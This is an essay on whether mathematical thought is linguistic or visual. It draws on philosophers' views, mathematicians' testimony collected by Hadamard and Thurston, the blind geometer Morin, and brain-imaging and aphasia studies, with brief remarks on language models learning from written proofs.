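# Is Mathematical Understanding Linguistic or Visual? Written Proofs, Wordless Thought and Language Models

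## What the question is

Mathematicians publish their results as text, in sentences and formulas arranged to be read in order. Many say that they think in images, motions or structures for which they have no words, and that the text comes afterwards. Philosophers have long disagreed about which of the two produces mathematical understanding. Kant wrote in 1781 that mathematics can achieve nothing by concepts alone and "hastens at once to intuition". His German word, *Anschauung*, covers both seeing and visual imagination. Bertrand Russell took the other side in 1901, writing that "in the best books there are no figures at all." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Visual Thinking in Mathematics* (2015) quotes both, and adds that by the late twentieth century opinion had shifted back towards pictures.

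A small theorem illustrates what they were disagreeing about. The first n odd numbers sum to n². For example, 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 and 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16.

The theorem can be shown in a picture. Three dots placed around a single dot in an L shape, one beside it, one below it and one in the corner between those, make a two-by-two square. Five more dots in a larger L make a three-by-three square, so 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. The next L takes seven. Enlarging a square with k dots on a side to the next size takes k dots along one edge, k along an adjacent edge and one in the corner, or 2k + 1 in total, so the numbers of dots added are the odd numbers in order.

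It also has a short proof by mathematical induction, which establishes a statement for every whole number by checking it for 1 and then showing that if it holds for one number, it holds for the next. For n = 1 the claim is 1 = 1². If it holds for some number k, then 1 + 3 + … + (2k − 1) = k². Adding the next odd number, 2k + 1, to both sides makes the right-hand side k² + 2k + 1, which is (k + 1)². The claim therefore holds for k + 1 as well, and so for every whole number.

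There is a decent case that the picture, rather than the induction, is the understanding. Someone who looks at the dots can read the formula off them, whereas the induction starts with the formula and confirms it. A student could check every line of the algebra without thinking of a square. But any drawing has a fixed number of dots, and the theorem is about all whole numbers. Deakin (2013), in *Proving infinitely many things for the price of two*, gives both versions and warns against trusting a pattern merely because it has held so far. If you mark points on a circle and join every pair with a straight line, with no three lines crossing at one spot, then one to five points give 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions inside the circle, but six points give 31. The dot pattern is better supported, since the drawing contains a reason why each border must have two more dots than the last, while nothing in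 the circle drawings is a reason for doubling. Still, a viewer has to notice that reason and see that it is general.

A third answer is that the understanding is separate from both the picture and the text. The equation k² + 2k + 1 = (k + 1)² expresses the border in algebra, as anyone who has grasped the theorem knows. Hamami and Morris (2023), in *Understanding in Mathematics*, propose that understanding a proof means rationally reconstructing the plan underneath it. Here the plan would be something like "grow the square one border at a time", and either version could lead a reader to it. This proposal is attractive, though it may make the two versions sound more alike than they are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on visual thinking, mathematicians often count two presentations as one proof if the central idea is the same, but anyone studying how people think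 as they follow a proof must also consider the order and structure of the steps.

The history of the theorem blurs the line further. In 1557 the Sicilian mathematician Francesco Maurolico wrote out a proof without a picture or a letter standing for an arbitrary number. He had already shown that a square plus the next odd number makes the next square. So, he wrote, 1 plus the next odd number makes 4; 4 plus the third odd number, 5, makes 9; 9 plus the fourth, 7, makes 16; and so on to infinity. Vacca (1909), in *Maurolycus, the First Discoverer of the Principle of Mathematical Induction*, printed the Latin and considered it the first use of mathematical induction. Vacca noted that elsewhere in Maurolico's book, he would often work through the first five cases and then declare that the argument carried over from the fifth place to any other. The reader of such a proof, like the reader of the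 dot picture, must still see that the argument doesn't depend on the particular numbers. Swetz and Katz (2008), in *Franciscus Maurolycus's Arithmeticorum libri duo*, are more guarded and call some of Maurolico's proofs "essentially" inductive. Historians also disagree about what counts as induction. By Deakin's account, David Fowler, a specialist in Greek mathematics, would have accepted the dot picture as a genuine induction because it can so easily be made rigorous, but Sabetai Unguru would not.

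### Four questions in one

Part of the trouble is that "is mathematics linguistic or visual?" runs together several questions:

1. In what form do people think mathematics?
2. In what form do they communicate it?
3. What form can justify a theorem, so that a person who has followed it is entitled to believe the result?
4. What form does a learner, human or machine, need as input?

An answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. For example, published papers are nearly all text, but they are weak evidence about how mathematicians think. William Thurston, a leading geometer, explained why in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994). He wrote that people take in visual information very well but have no good built-in way of turning an inner spatial understanding back into a drawing, so mathematicians have fewer and poorer figures in their papers than in their heads. A paper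 without figures may therefore come from someone who thought entirely in figures.

How a person thinks of a theorem is also a separate question from what justifies it. Someone who finds a theorem by imagining a shape still needs a proof to justify it to others, and someone who thinks in sentences can be convinced by a diagram. Joining six points on a circle with chords makes at most 31 regions, although the maximum counts for one to five points (1, 2, 4, 8, 16) suggest 32. It is natural to see a doubling pattern in those counts, but the pattern provides very little justification for expecting it to continue.

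As for input, Harriss and Stange (2026), in *Mathematical Illustration*, describe how the French engineering schools founded in the eighteenth century taught advanced geometry more through drawing models than through lectures. Gaspard Monge, who designed the first curriculum of the École Polytechnique, wanted students to train the hand along with the intelligence, and on Harriss and Stange's reading the students learned something that no text contained. A student might well need a drawing to learn a theorem whose proof never uses it. A machine might also learn the odd-number theorem from text alone. That would show that text is enough for that machine, but not what went on in Monge's students, or even what form the theorem takes inside the machine.

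The answer may also differ between areas of mathematics. The online magazine Plus raised the possibility that geometry and topology use different brain functions from algebra, which is more like language. Thurston similarly suspected that it is hard to write a document in geometry that reflects how people think, but that papers in some algebraic fields come much closer to conveying the life of the subject.

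### What "linguistic" and "visual" can mean

"Linguistic" has at least three senses. It can mean spoken language, such as the English or Italian in which one mathematician explains a proof to another. It can mean written symbols, such as a page of algebra that few people could follow by ear. It can also mean an inner code, which philosophers call a language of thought. This is a hypothesised system in the mind that builds complicated thoughts out of simple concepts by rules, much as a grammar builds sentences, though nobody speaks it.

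The first two are linked. Thurston remarks that people remember the formula for solving quadratic equations as a chant, and that the notation most calculus students know has only one verb, the equals sign. Students who need a verb therefore use the equals sign, and write x³ = 3x² when they mean that the derivative of x³ is 3x².

"Visual" is just as loose. It can mean seeing dots on paper, picturing the same dots with your eyes shut, or thinking spatially, which is reasoning with shape, position and motion and need not involve sight or vivid mental pictures. For example, a blind person can run a finger around the edge of a pegboard and feel that the next border needs two more pegs. People who say they "see" a proof may mean any of these.

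The two lists also overlap. Written algebra is something we look at, and moving a term across an equation partly means rearranging marks on the page. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry counts work with arrays of symbols as visual thinking, and says nobody disputes that it can be essential to a proof; the dispute is over diagrams. So the claim that mathematics "is not linguistic" is unclear until we know which sense of "linguistic" is meant. Mathematics might depend on symbols but not on spoken language, or it might depend on neither and be done entirely in an inner code.

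### Informal proof, formal proof and serialisation

The induction given above is an informal proof, an argument in ordinary mathematical prose and notation, written to convince and inform other mathematicians. It contains three dots that mean "and so on", and it moves from k² + 2k + 1 to (k + 1)² without naming a rule. A formal proof is a derivation in a fixed symbolic language in which every step follows a stated rule, so that a machine can check it. To make the odd-number proof formal, one would have to replace the dots with a definition, for instance that the sum of no odd numbers is 0 and that the sum of the first n + 1 of them is the sum of the first n plus 2n + 1. One would also have to justify each step of the algebra by a named law. People now write and check such proofs in programs called proof assistants, such as Lean.

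The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Mathematical Practice* (2026) describes a dispute over how the two kinds of proof are related. On the Standard View, a proof is rigorous if and only if one can translate it into a formal derivation. Saunders Mac Lane, who held this view, described a proof in practice as a sketch detailed enough for a "routine translation". Critics doubt that the translation is routine. Fenner Tanswell objects that a single informal proof corresponds to many formal ones. The informal proof about the odd numbers is an example, since it doesn't specify whether the sum is a rule for adding one more term or a total over a finite set. Silvia De Toffoli adds that mathematicians sometimes accept a proof on other grounds, such as a visualisation they know to be reliable, and only then infer that someone could formalise it.

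The most useful comment here seems to be Solomon Feferman's argument that the Standard View is a thesis about what is possible in principle and has nothing to do with conviction or understanding. If he is right, the view could be entirely correct about justification and still leave open how people think. Formal proofs also don't have to be made of sentences, since logicians have built formal systems whose steps are diagrams.

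A written proof, formal or informal, is normally a single sequence of symbols, while most ideas are structures whose parts are related in many ways at once. Serialisation is the process of turning such a structure into a sequence from which a reader can rebuild it, and reconstruction is the reader's rebuilding of it. Thurston describes both processes when he says that writers translate their ideas into symbols and logic, and readers try to translate them back.

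In the square of sixteen dots, each dot belongs to a row, a column and a border. The expression 4 × 4 describes only the rows and columns, and 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 describes only the borders. The equation between them states that the totals agree but leaves out the positions of the dots, which are the reason they agree. A writer could include the positions by numbering the rows and columns from the corner where the first dot was placed, and saying that a dot belongs to border k when the larger of its two numbers is k. A reader who had never seen the picture could then draw it from the text. So some of what is lost between the idea and the page is lost because of what the writer chose to write down.

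### The main positions

People have taken roughly four positions on the form of mathematical thought. One is that it is wordless and that text only records it. The best-known support for this view is the testimony of mathematicians, which Jacques Hadamard collected in 1945. Another is that writing symbols is part of the thinking, because a good notation lets people carry out reasoning they could not manage without it. Harriss and Stange report a version of this view from the philosopher Valeria Giardino that includes diagrams as well as notations.

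Thurston held that thought uses several faculties, including language, spatial and bodily sense, logic, metaphor and a sense of process in time. These work together loosely, and thoughts can be translated from one to another. The remaining position is that we think in an inner code that is neither words nor pictures. On that view, the odd-number theorem might be stored in the mind as something like a short set of instructions (start with one, add a border, make the next border two longer) that a person could use to produce the drawing or the formula.

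The linguistic and visual views are less exclusive than they look. A mathematician whose thinking feels wordless may be using an inner code without being aware of it, and could not tell by introspection. Someone might also find the odd-number theorem without symbols but need them for a forty-page calculation.

This question had little practical importance for a long time. It matters now because language models, AI systems trained mainly to predict text, learn largely from the written record and can prove major theorems. If that record leaves out what mathematicians understand, the models must either reconstruct the missing part or work without it. If they work without it, people may receive proofs that are, in Harriss and Stange's phrase, "certified but unilluminating".

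## What mathematicians say about how they think

The best-known testimony that mathematicians think without words comes from Jacques Hadamard, a French mathematician who lectured in New York in 1943 on how people make discoveries. In 1902 and 1904, the journal *L'Enseignement Mathématique* had published a questionnaire with the help of two Geneva psychologists. Its thirtieth question asked what mental images or "internal word" mathematicians used. Hadamard (1945), in *The Psychology of Invention in the Mathematical Field*, complained that hardly anyone of note had replied, so he asked some leading mathematicians himself. He asked only people born or living in America, because he had already left Europe when the idea came to him. He named a handful of them and didn't say how many had answered.

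Hadamard reported that practically all of these mathematicians thought without words and without algebraic or other precise signs. They used vague images, most often visual but sometimes of movement. He said the same of himself: words vanished as soon as he began to think a question over and came back only when he had solved it or given up. He used algebra for easy calculations, but for anything harder he found the symbols "too heavy a baggage".

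His example was Euclid's proof that the prime numbers never run out. Suppose you want a prime greater than 11. Multiply together all the primes up to 11 and add 1, which gives 2311. Dividing 2311 by any of those primes leaves a remainder of 1, so any prime that does divide it must be greater than 11. Hadamard set out the steps next to what he saw in his mind:

| Step in the proof | Hadamard's mental picture |
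|---|---|
| Take the primes from 2 to 11 | A confused mass |
| Multiply them to get a number N | A point some way from the mass |
| Add 1 to N | A second point just beyond the first |
| N + 1 is prime or has a prime divisor, which is the prime we want | A place somewhere between the mass and the first point |

These pictures contain no facts about primes. They don't show the remainder of 1, which makes the proof work, and nobody could recover Euclid's argument from a blob and two points. The square of dots is different, because a viewer can read the theorem about odd numbers from it. Hadamard said he needed the pictures to keep all the parts of the argument in view at once, and that they had to be vague because a precise picture might mislead him. If he wrote the product on a blackboard, the picture disappeared, since he now had the formula to look at. Bernard Koopman, one of the mathematicians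 who answered him, similarly described his images as symbolic rather than diagrammatic.

Some mathematicians did report thinking with words or symbols. George Birkhoff, then among the most eminent mathematicians in America, pictured algebraic symbols and worked with them in his head. Norbert Wiener thought sometimes with words and sometimes without. Jesse Douglas usually thought without words, but occasionally noticed the rhythm of some words, aware only of how many syllables they had. George Pólya told Hadamard that the decisive idea often came together with "a well-turned word or sentence", and that a well-chosen letter could help in the same way. When he taught in German, he pointed out to students that z and w were the initials of *Zahl* (number) and *Wert* (value), which were what the letters stood for in the theory. Hadamard replied that even Pólya let one word stand for a whole line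 of thought and so wasn't thinking in sentences. That seems fair, but Pólya was still using words to think.

Albert Einstein's letter reached Hadamard as the book was going to press. Einstein wrote that words, written or spoken, seemed to play no role in his thinking. He worked with "certain signs and more or less clear images", which he could call up and combine at will, and which were visual and in some cases muscular. He had to search laboriously for words only after he could repeat this play of associations at will. When words came, he heard them rather than saw them. People often cite the letter as evidence for visual thinking, though it also mentions signs and muscular elements. Einstein also said that the play of associations was meant to be analogous to the logical connections he was looking for.

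The essayist Henrik Karlsson overstates Hadamard's result in *When is it better to think without words?* He writes that the mathematicians almost universally denied thinking in words, images or equations, and described things like vibrations in the hands and blurry shapes, but Hadamard's own summary was that the images were mostly visual. Karlsson also gives a good counter-example, the physicist Richard Feynman. When an interviewer called Feynman's notes a record of work done in his head, Feynman objected that he had done the work on the paper.

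### Analysts, geometers and Brouwer

Forty years before Hadamard's book, Henri Poincaré argued in *Intuition and Logic in Mathematics* (1905) that there are two kinds of mathematical mind, analysts and geometers. He thought that people are born one or the other and remain so whatever subject they work on. The analyst Charles Méray took several pages to prove that an angle can be divided into any number of equal parts, which most people would consider obvious. The geometer Felix Klein wanted to know whether a certain kind of function always exists on an abstract surface. He imagined a metal surface with two points connected to a battery, and argued that the current must flow and its distribution would define the function.

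Poincaré was mostly inferring how other mathematicians thought from their behaviour. He noted that Joseph Bertrand traced figures in the air as he lectured. Sophus Lie's books might leave a reader in doubt, but anyone who talked to him "saw at once that he thought in pictures."

Charles Hermite did not fit Poincaré's classification of mathematicians. He never evoked an image in conversation, yet abstract objects seemed to be like living beings to him, and he disliked reasoning from the general to the particular. To account for him, Poincaré proposed a second sort of intuition, of number and logical form, which works without the senses. Poincaré thought this kind was rare and that most mathematicians who discover things rely on the imagination.

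Hadamard had attended Hermite's lectures and was astonished that anyone could class him as a logician. Hermite would write down an identity that was certainly correct, but nobody could guess how he had found it. He also had "a kind of positive hatred for geometry". Hadamard therefore considered mathematicians intuitive if their ideas combined deep in the unconscious, whether or not they used pictures. Hermite seems to have understood mathematics intuitively without picturing it. The evidence is second-hand, though, and Hadamard wished that Hermite had left observations of his own.

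The Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer went much further. In *Lectures on Intuitionism*, a course he gave at Cambridge in 1951, Brouwer (1981) called mathematics "an essentially languageless activity of the mind" because he thought it begins with the experience of time. As Van Dalen explains it, one sensation gives way to another while you still remember the first, so you are aware of two things. If you ignore what the sensations were, you are left with a bare pair, which Brouwer called a "twoity". Adding one more unit gives three, and so on through the whole numbers, all without words. Language comes afterwards, to help people remember their constructions and describe them to others, and Brouwer thought it could never create new mathematics by itself.

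Brouwer drew a consequence that most mathematicians refused to accept. If words only accompany constructions, then someone can follow the rules of logic correctly and end up with a sentence that has no construction behind it. He therefore rejected the general rule that every statement is either true or false. In 1951 nobody could find the string 0123456789 in the decimal expansion of π or prove that it was absent, so for Brouwer it made no sense to say that the string either occurs or doesn't. (Computers have since found it, a possibility he had allowed for.)

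Brouwer's account is a theory of what mathematics is, rather than a report of his own thinking like Einstein's. Franchella (2023) traces the theory to a spiritual conviction that people can be happy only by remaining within their inner selves. It also doesn't support the visual view, because Brouwer's mathematics starts from time rather than space.

### Thurston's many ways and Bessis's secret

Thurston's account has the advantage of describing how one person understands one familiar idea, the derivative, which measures how fast a quantity is changing. For the function x² at x = 3, the derivative is 6. Thurston listed seven ways to think of it, which in this case come to:

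- **Infinitesimal:** the ratio of an infinitely small change in x² to the change in x that causes it.
- **Symbolic:** the rule that turns xⁿ into nxⁿ⁻¹, and so x² into 2x, which is 6 here.
- **Logical:** for any margin of error you name, however small, the ratio of the changes stays within that margin of 6 once the change in x is small enough.
- **Geometric:** the slope of the line that touches the curve y = x² at that point.
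- **Rate:** the speed, after 3 seconds, of something that travels t² metres in t seconds.
- **Approximation:** near 3, x² is very close to 9 + 6(x − 3), and no other straight-line formula fits as well.
- **Microscopic:** what you see as you magnify the curve more and more, until it looks like a straight line that climbs 6 units for every unit across.

Thurston could remember learning each of these as something new and working to reconcile it with the others. He stressed that they are ways of thinking, not rival definitions, and that the differences between them start to vanish once someone writes them all out precisely. The list has no natural end. He included entry number 37, which involves a "Lagrangian section of the cotangent bundle", to show that an image that is clear to one person can intimidate another. At least two of the seven rely mainly on symbols and logic, two are pictures and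 one is motion. Someone who has all of them understands the derivative in words, in pictures and in several other ways.

Thurston's list of mental faculties has the same mixture. Language comes first, as "an important tool for thinking, not just for communication". Under spatial sense, he remarked that people think better about structures large enough to walk around in than about small objects in the hand. Under logic, he noted that excellent mathematicians often don't know the standard formal use of "for all" and "there exists", though they all do the reasoning those phrases stand for. Another faculty is trained response, as when a pupil sees 3927 × 253 and starts to write one number above the other. Thurston also put a lot of effort into listening for intuitions and associations, and found that words, logic and detailed pictures could all interfere with them.

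Thurston says people lack "inverse vision", the ability to draw what they picture. This makes mathematicians' testimony harder to check. If a mathematician claims to see a shape and then draws it badly, we can't tell from the drawing whether the inner image was rich or poor.

David Bessis, a mathematician who left research to found a machine-learning company, has a different explanation for why so little of this is written down. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, he distinguishes "official math", the system of axioms and deductions, from "secret math", which includes the reasons people invented that system and the odd mental techniques they use to extend it. He says mathematicians give one another credit for theorems and treat talk of intuition as slightly embarrassing.

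His own example complicates any simple link between secret mathematics and wordless thought, because a vague intuition led him to better words. The proof of what he considers his second-best theorem took only a few pages once he had the preliminaries right. The hard part was sensing that there should be "something like" that theorem and finding concepts in which to state it. He says the real innovation was the language that made the theorem possible, especially two definitions.

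### How far to trust the witnesses

Nearly everyone quoted so far is famous. Bessis suggests this is because a mathematician with a Fields Medal, one of the subject's highest honours, can say such things without risk. Thurston, who had one, wrote near the end of his life that he no longer had reason to fear others' judgement. Hanna and Larvor (2020), in *As Thurston Says?*, object to drawing general conclusions from isolated quotations like these. They review studies in which mathematicians' opinions about their own practice were diverse and unstable, and use the reception of Thurston's essay as an example.

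Harriss and Stange admit to the same habit. They add that Thurston was replying to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had complained that he announced a major result without publishing a full proof, leaving other researchers with a "roadblock rather than an inspiration". He was partly defending his own way of working, which is a reason for caution about his wider claims on what matters in mathematics, though it doesn't make his description of the derivative wrong.

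A larger sample would help show whether Hadamard's finding still holds, but the survey behind *Mathematicians on Creativity* doesn't provide one, because it left out the question about mental images and inner words. The survey, begun in 2002, put five of the other old questions to prizewinners and members of learned academies. These dealt with inspiration, chance and habits of work, and the answers were varied and sometimes contradictory. Joseph Doob dismissed the subject with "Creative process is for the birds." Elwyn Berlekamp said he learned most of what he knew from conversation and blackboard discussions, and was not very good at learning by reading.

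People are also bad at imagining minds unlike their own. The philologist Max Müller insisted that thought without words is impossible. Francis Galton, a pioneer of statistics, answered that he thought without them and had to move to "quite another intellectual plane" to put his results into language. Hadamard sided with Galton, but admitted that he could not understand how anyone could think in words without being misled by them. Nationalism made these misjudgments worse. In 1893 Klein credited the "Teutonic race" with strong spatial intuition and the Latin and Hebrew races with logic. By 1915 the French physicist Pierre Duhem was writing that German mathematicians had no intuition. Hadamard thought both claims absurd.

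Introspection also has limits as evidence. Hadamard conceded that thinking and watching yourself think may interfere with each other, though he believed this mattered less for discovery than for other mental activities. He was also recalling, about half a century later, how he had pictured one problem in 1892. The psychologist Alfred Binet had tried to get more reliable reports by giving people words and questions and immediately asking what had come to mind. He worked mainly with two girls in his own family, aged thirteen and fourteen. One, Armande, reported that images came only when she had run out of thoughts, and faded when the thoughts began again. This was unexpected enough that Binet probably hadn't suggested it to her. But Binet's hardest task was something like imagining what to do with three free hours, and Hadamard doubted that the results applied to concentrated work on a problem.

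### Shape without sight

The best evidence that spatial thinking doesn't require sight comes from Bernard Morin, a French geometer who was blind from the age of six and is known for showing how to turn a sphere inside out. M-Phi's *What is it like to be a blind mathematician?* (2011) explains that the surface may pass through itself but may not be punctured, ripped, creased or pinched. Stephen Smale proved in the late 1950s that a sphere can be turned inside out under these rules, but he didn't show how, and finding an explicit method remained a challenge for years. An article quoted in Mind Hacks' *Inner visions of seven dimensional space* (2011) credits Morin with first exhibiting one, in 1967.

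Morin considered his blindness an advantage in this problem. One plausible reason is that the moving surface folds through itself in layers, and a person looking at a solid model sees only the outermost. The mathematician Alexei Sossinsky has claimed more generally that blind people have an "undeformed, directly 3-dimensional intuition of space", presumably in contrast to sighted people, whose eyes receive flat images. A reader of Mind Hacks disputed the perceptual basis of this claim, and Morin's case alone can't settle the matter. He also had some sight in early childhood, so his case doesn't show what someone blind from birth could do.

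Morin does show that a person can do spatial mathematics at the highest level without looking at anything. He seems to have used the same ability outside mathematics. *The World of Blind Mathematicians* describes him pointing out details of a complicated surface to a visitor, on a poster he couldn't see. The topologist Louis Kauffman (2009), in *blind logicians and mathematicians*, recalled that Morin once guided him and others around Strasbourg, pointing out the landmarks while they helped him walk.

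Some sighted people report having no mental pictures, a condition called aphantasia, but they may still know perfectly well where the furniture stands in a dark room. We can't tell from Poincaré's memories whether Hermite had aphantasia, but a mathematician with no mental pictures and a strong sense of structure might well have made the same impression. So when mathematicians report thinking without words, we can't assume they think in images.

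Words may have been present even when mathematicians didn't notice them. Hadamard distinguished the centre of consciousness from its fringe, and said that while he worked, the vague picture occupied the centre and the steps of the argument stayed at the fringe. In a footnote he granted that words were probably at the fringe too. Einstein doubted that anyone is ever fully conscious of their thinking. The testimony is good evidence that many mathematicians work for long stretches without noticing any words, though Pólya and Feynman show that this isn't true of all of them. Only measurements of the brain could show whether its language areas are idle during those stretches.

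## What brain scans and language loss show

Most of the evidence on whether the brain's language areas are idle during mathematics comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). It detects changes in blood oxygen, which follow the activity of nearby nerve cells by a few seconds. The whole brain is always active to some degree, so a scan of someone doing algebra means little on its own. Researchers therefore compare scans from two tasks and look for areas that respond more to one than to the other.

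The language areas are hard to locate because their exact position varies from person to person, and some of them lie right beside areas that respond to almost any difficult task. If researchers average many brains together, these neighbouring areas overlap in the result, and one spot can seem to handle both language and algebra even if no single person has such a spot.

Evelina Fedorenko, a neuroscientist at MIT, and her colleagues therefore locate the areas separately in each volunteer. The volunteer reads sentences and lists of made-up words. Both involve looking at letters and sounding them out, but only the sentences have grammar and meaning. The areas that respond more to the sentences are that person's language network, and the researchers then measure those same areas during a new task. *The language network as a natural kind within the broader landscape* (Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev,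 2024) describes the network as areas in the left frontal and temporal lobes. It responds to both spoken and written language, and damage to it impairs language.

### Mathematicians in the scanner

In the main study of experts, *Origins of the brain networks for advanced mathematics in expert mathematicians*, Amalric and Dehaene (2016) scanned 15 professional mathematicians and 15 humanities academics of equal standing. The volunteers heard 90 short statements. After each one, they had four seconds to think and then pressed a button for true, false or meaningless. Algebra, analysis, topology and geometry had 18 statements each, such as "A finite left-invariant measure over a compact group is bi-invariant." The other 18 were about subjects like history, for example whether the ancient Greeks enslaved citizens who couldn't pay their debts. The meaningless statements were grammatical sentences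 made from pieces of other statements.

The mathematicians judged 63% of the mathematical statements and 65% of the nonmathematical ones correctly, so the two sets were about equally hard for them. The humanities scholars scored 64% on general knowledge but only 37% on mathematics, where guessing would give 33%.

When the mathematicians thought about mathematics, activity rose on both sides of the brain in the intraparietal sulci (grooves towards the top and back of the head), the lower temporal lobes, and parts of the prefrontal cortex behind the forehead. The language areas responded while the volunteers were listening, as they would to any speech, but no more to mathematics than to general knowledge, and sometimes less. The averaged images showed a very small overlap between mathematics and language in one left frontal area. The overlap was not significant when Amalric and Dehaene looked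 at individual brains, as you would expect if it came from blurring in the averaged images.

These regions respond to many kinds of effort, so Amalric and Dehaene checked whether difficulty explained the extra activity. They compared the mathematical statements each mathematician had found easy with the general-knowledge statements they had found difficult. The easy mathematics still produced more activity in the same regions.

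The scans also give little support to the idea that algebra is more like language and geometry more like seeing. All four fields activated the same regions, with a small extra response to geometry towards the back of the brain. Statements that the mathematicians rated as easier to picture produced somewhat more activity in two areas in the left hemisphere.

The study is evidence against mathematicians thinking in something like French sentences, but it is compatible with their thinking in algebraic symbols. The regions that responded to advanced mathematics overlapped with those that responded to simple subtraction and the sight of numerals in both mathematicians and humanities scholars. Part of the lower temporal lobe also responded more strongly to written formulas in the mathematicians, probably because they had spent years reading formulas.

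Those statements were difficult, and people might handle familiar mathematics differently. Many of us learned our multiplication tables by reciting them, so recalling memorised facts may be more likely to involve language. Amalric and Dehaene (2019), in *A distinct cortical network for mathematical knowledge in the human brain*, gave 14 mathematicians, five of them from the earlier study, statements they could judge in a second or two, such as (a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab. All 60 mathematical statements raised activity in the mathematical regions, and all 12 general statements lowered it. Three of the seven language areas showed no significant response to the algebra, although the volunteers heard it spoken.

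The language areas responded more to geometry than to algebra, but the geometrical statements also had more complicated grammar. "Any equilateral triangle can be divided into two right triangles" takes more parsing than a formula built around "is equal to". The more grammatical markers a statement had, such as verb endings and plurals, the more the language areas responded. In a second experiment, Amalric and Dehaene matched the grammar of mathematical and nonmathematical sentences, such as "The sine function is periodical" and "London buses are red". The language areas responded about equally to both kinds. The mathematical regions still responded more to the mathematical sentences, but the difference was less clear than in the first experiment, since only 27 of the 48 mathematical statements raised activity there.

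The clearest sign of visual thinking in this work came from problems in trigonometry and complex numbers, which people can often solve by picturing a point on a circle. These problems activated the usual mathematical regions, but they also activated parts of the visual cortex, at the back of the brain, more than memorised facts and algebra did. So some mathematics seems to involve something like seeing, but most of the problems in these experiments didn't need it.

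The network also doesn't depend on having learned mathematics by sight. Amalric, Denghien and Dehaene (2018), in *On the role of visual experience in mathematical development*, gave both sets of statements to three blind mathematicians. One had gradually lost his sight between the ages of 3 and 10, another had become blind at 11, and the third was blind from birth. On the simpler set they averaged 78.6%, the same as sighted mathematicians, and activated the same regions. On the harder set two of them did slightly better than the sighted average. The man blind from birth scored only 44% on the harder set and showed little activity, perhaps because he had less mathematical training than the others, but on the simpler set his scans looked much like everyone else's. His case adds to Morin's because Morin could see until he was six.

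All three men also had extra activity in the visual cortex. They may have been forming mental images, or their visual cortex, which contains maps of space, may have taken over related spatial work. Or it may have taken on a completely new job, as it seems to in blind people who use it for language. The man blind from birth reported vivid imagery for the simpler geometry, which fits the first explanation, but sighted mathematicians also reported plenty of imagery without the extra activity. Amalric and colleagues concluded that they couldn't choose between the three explanations, which seems right with so few people.

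### Reasoning after the loss of language

Scans can show that a brain area is active during a task, but not that the task requires it. To test that, researchers study people with aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage. In *Agrammatic but numerate* (2005), Rosemary Varley and colleagues described three men with large injuries on the left side of the brain. The men had severe trouble with grammar and some trouble with number words, but could still add, subtract, multiply and divide, and solve problems with brackets.

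This is surprising because arithmetic has something like a grammar. Order changes the meaning of 12 − 5 and 5 − 12, just as it does with "the man chased the lion" and "the lion chased the man". The men could still use order and brackets in arithmetic when they could no longer use word order properly in sentences.

Algebra seems to be separate from language too. In *Thought beyond language* (2012), Martin Monti, Lawrence Parsons and Daniel Osherson scanned people as they judged whether two algebraic statements, or two sentences, were equivalent. According to Amalric and Dehaene's summary, the algebraic statements engaged the intraparietal sulci, while the sentences engaged left frontal and temporal areas.

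Logic is a harder test because people usually learn and practise it in words. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning reveals that the language of thought*, scanned 29 adults, with at least 17 doing each task. In an inductive task, volunteers worked out a general rule from examples. A volunteer might see the list 5, 7 turn into 7, 5, 7, guess that the rule was "copy the last number to the front", and try it on a new list. The researchers compared brain activity while people looked for a rule with activity while they applied one they had been told.

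The other main task tested deduction, which means judging whether a conclusion follows from given statements. In an easy problem, volunteers read that if a block is large, it isn't yellow, and that the block is large. They then judged whether it follows that the block isn't yellow. In a hard problem, they read the same rule but learned that the block is yellow, and judged whether it follows that the block isn't large. The sentences in both problems are similar, so any extra brain activity during the hard ones should come from the logic.

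The language network responded to these problems about as strongly as to ordinary sentences, but no more to the hard ones than to the easy ones. A third task, with patterns of shapes, gave a similar result. Looking for a rule raised the network's activity slightly, but the difference in activity between sentences and made-up words was more than four times as large. The paper's claim that reasoning doesn't engage the network at all is therefore a little too strong for induction.

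Kean and colleagues also tested two men with severe aphasia, S.A. and G.S. Neither could reliably tell who did what in "The diver splashed the dolphin". But S.A. worked out 19 of the 25 number rules he attempted and G.S. 39 of 40, in line with the scores of 40 people without brain damage. They also solved 25 and 26 out of 30 pattern puzzles, well above the average for their ages. Kean and Fedorenko's department, MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, reports that the men could use gestures or a sketch to explain the rules they had found.

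Two people are far too few to estimate how often aphasia spares reasoning, but one clear case would show that reasoning without much language is possible. A bigger limitation is that the men couldn't attempt the "if… then" problems, which have to be read. The pattern puzzles require some induction as well as deduction, so the evidence that deduction by itself doesn't need language comes mostly from the scans.

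Other studies point the opposite way. *Deductive‐reasoning brain networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) combined the results of 38 articles and found that deduction activates several areas on the left, including the inferior frontal gyrus, which contains part of the language network. *Neural basis of linguistic factors involved in thought*, a study of native signers, also found activity in left language areas during a reasoning task, along with many other areas in both hemispheres. Neither result is easy to dismiss, but the first study has the blurring problem again because it combines published locations from many brains. Its 38 articles also compared reasoning with a baseline, and if the baseline involved less reading, reading could explain some of the difference.

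Arithmetic does not always survive aphasia. *Numerical Cognition in Neurodegenerative Disorders*, a review, describes a study by Macoir and colleagues in which 14 people with a progressive form of aphasia did worse than 28 healthy people on number tasks, especially calculation. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for language ability, which suggests that the disease had also damaged something else. Kean and colleagues make the same point about strokes, which can destroy language areas and nearby areas together. A patient who has lost language but kept arithmetic is therefore more informative than one who has lost both.

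If the language network isn't doing the reasoning, some other part of the brain must be. In the 2026 study, the number rules and patterns engaged the multiple-demand network, a set of frontal and parietal areas that respond to many difficult tasks, including reading computer code. The "if… then" problems engaged other frontal and parietal areas instead. A preprint by Kean and colleagues, *A human brain network specialized for abstract formal reasoning*, describes a separate frontal network that responds to deduction, induction, and multiplication and division problems. This could be important for mathematics, although multiplication problems are very different from advanced subjects such as topology.

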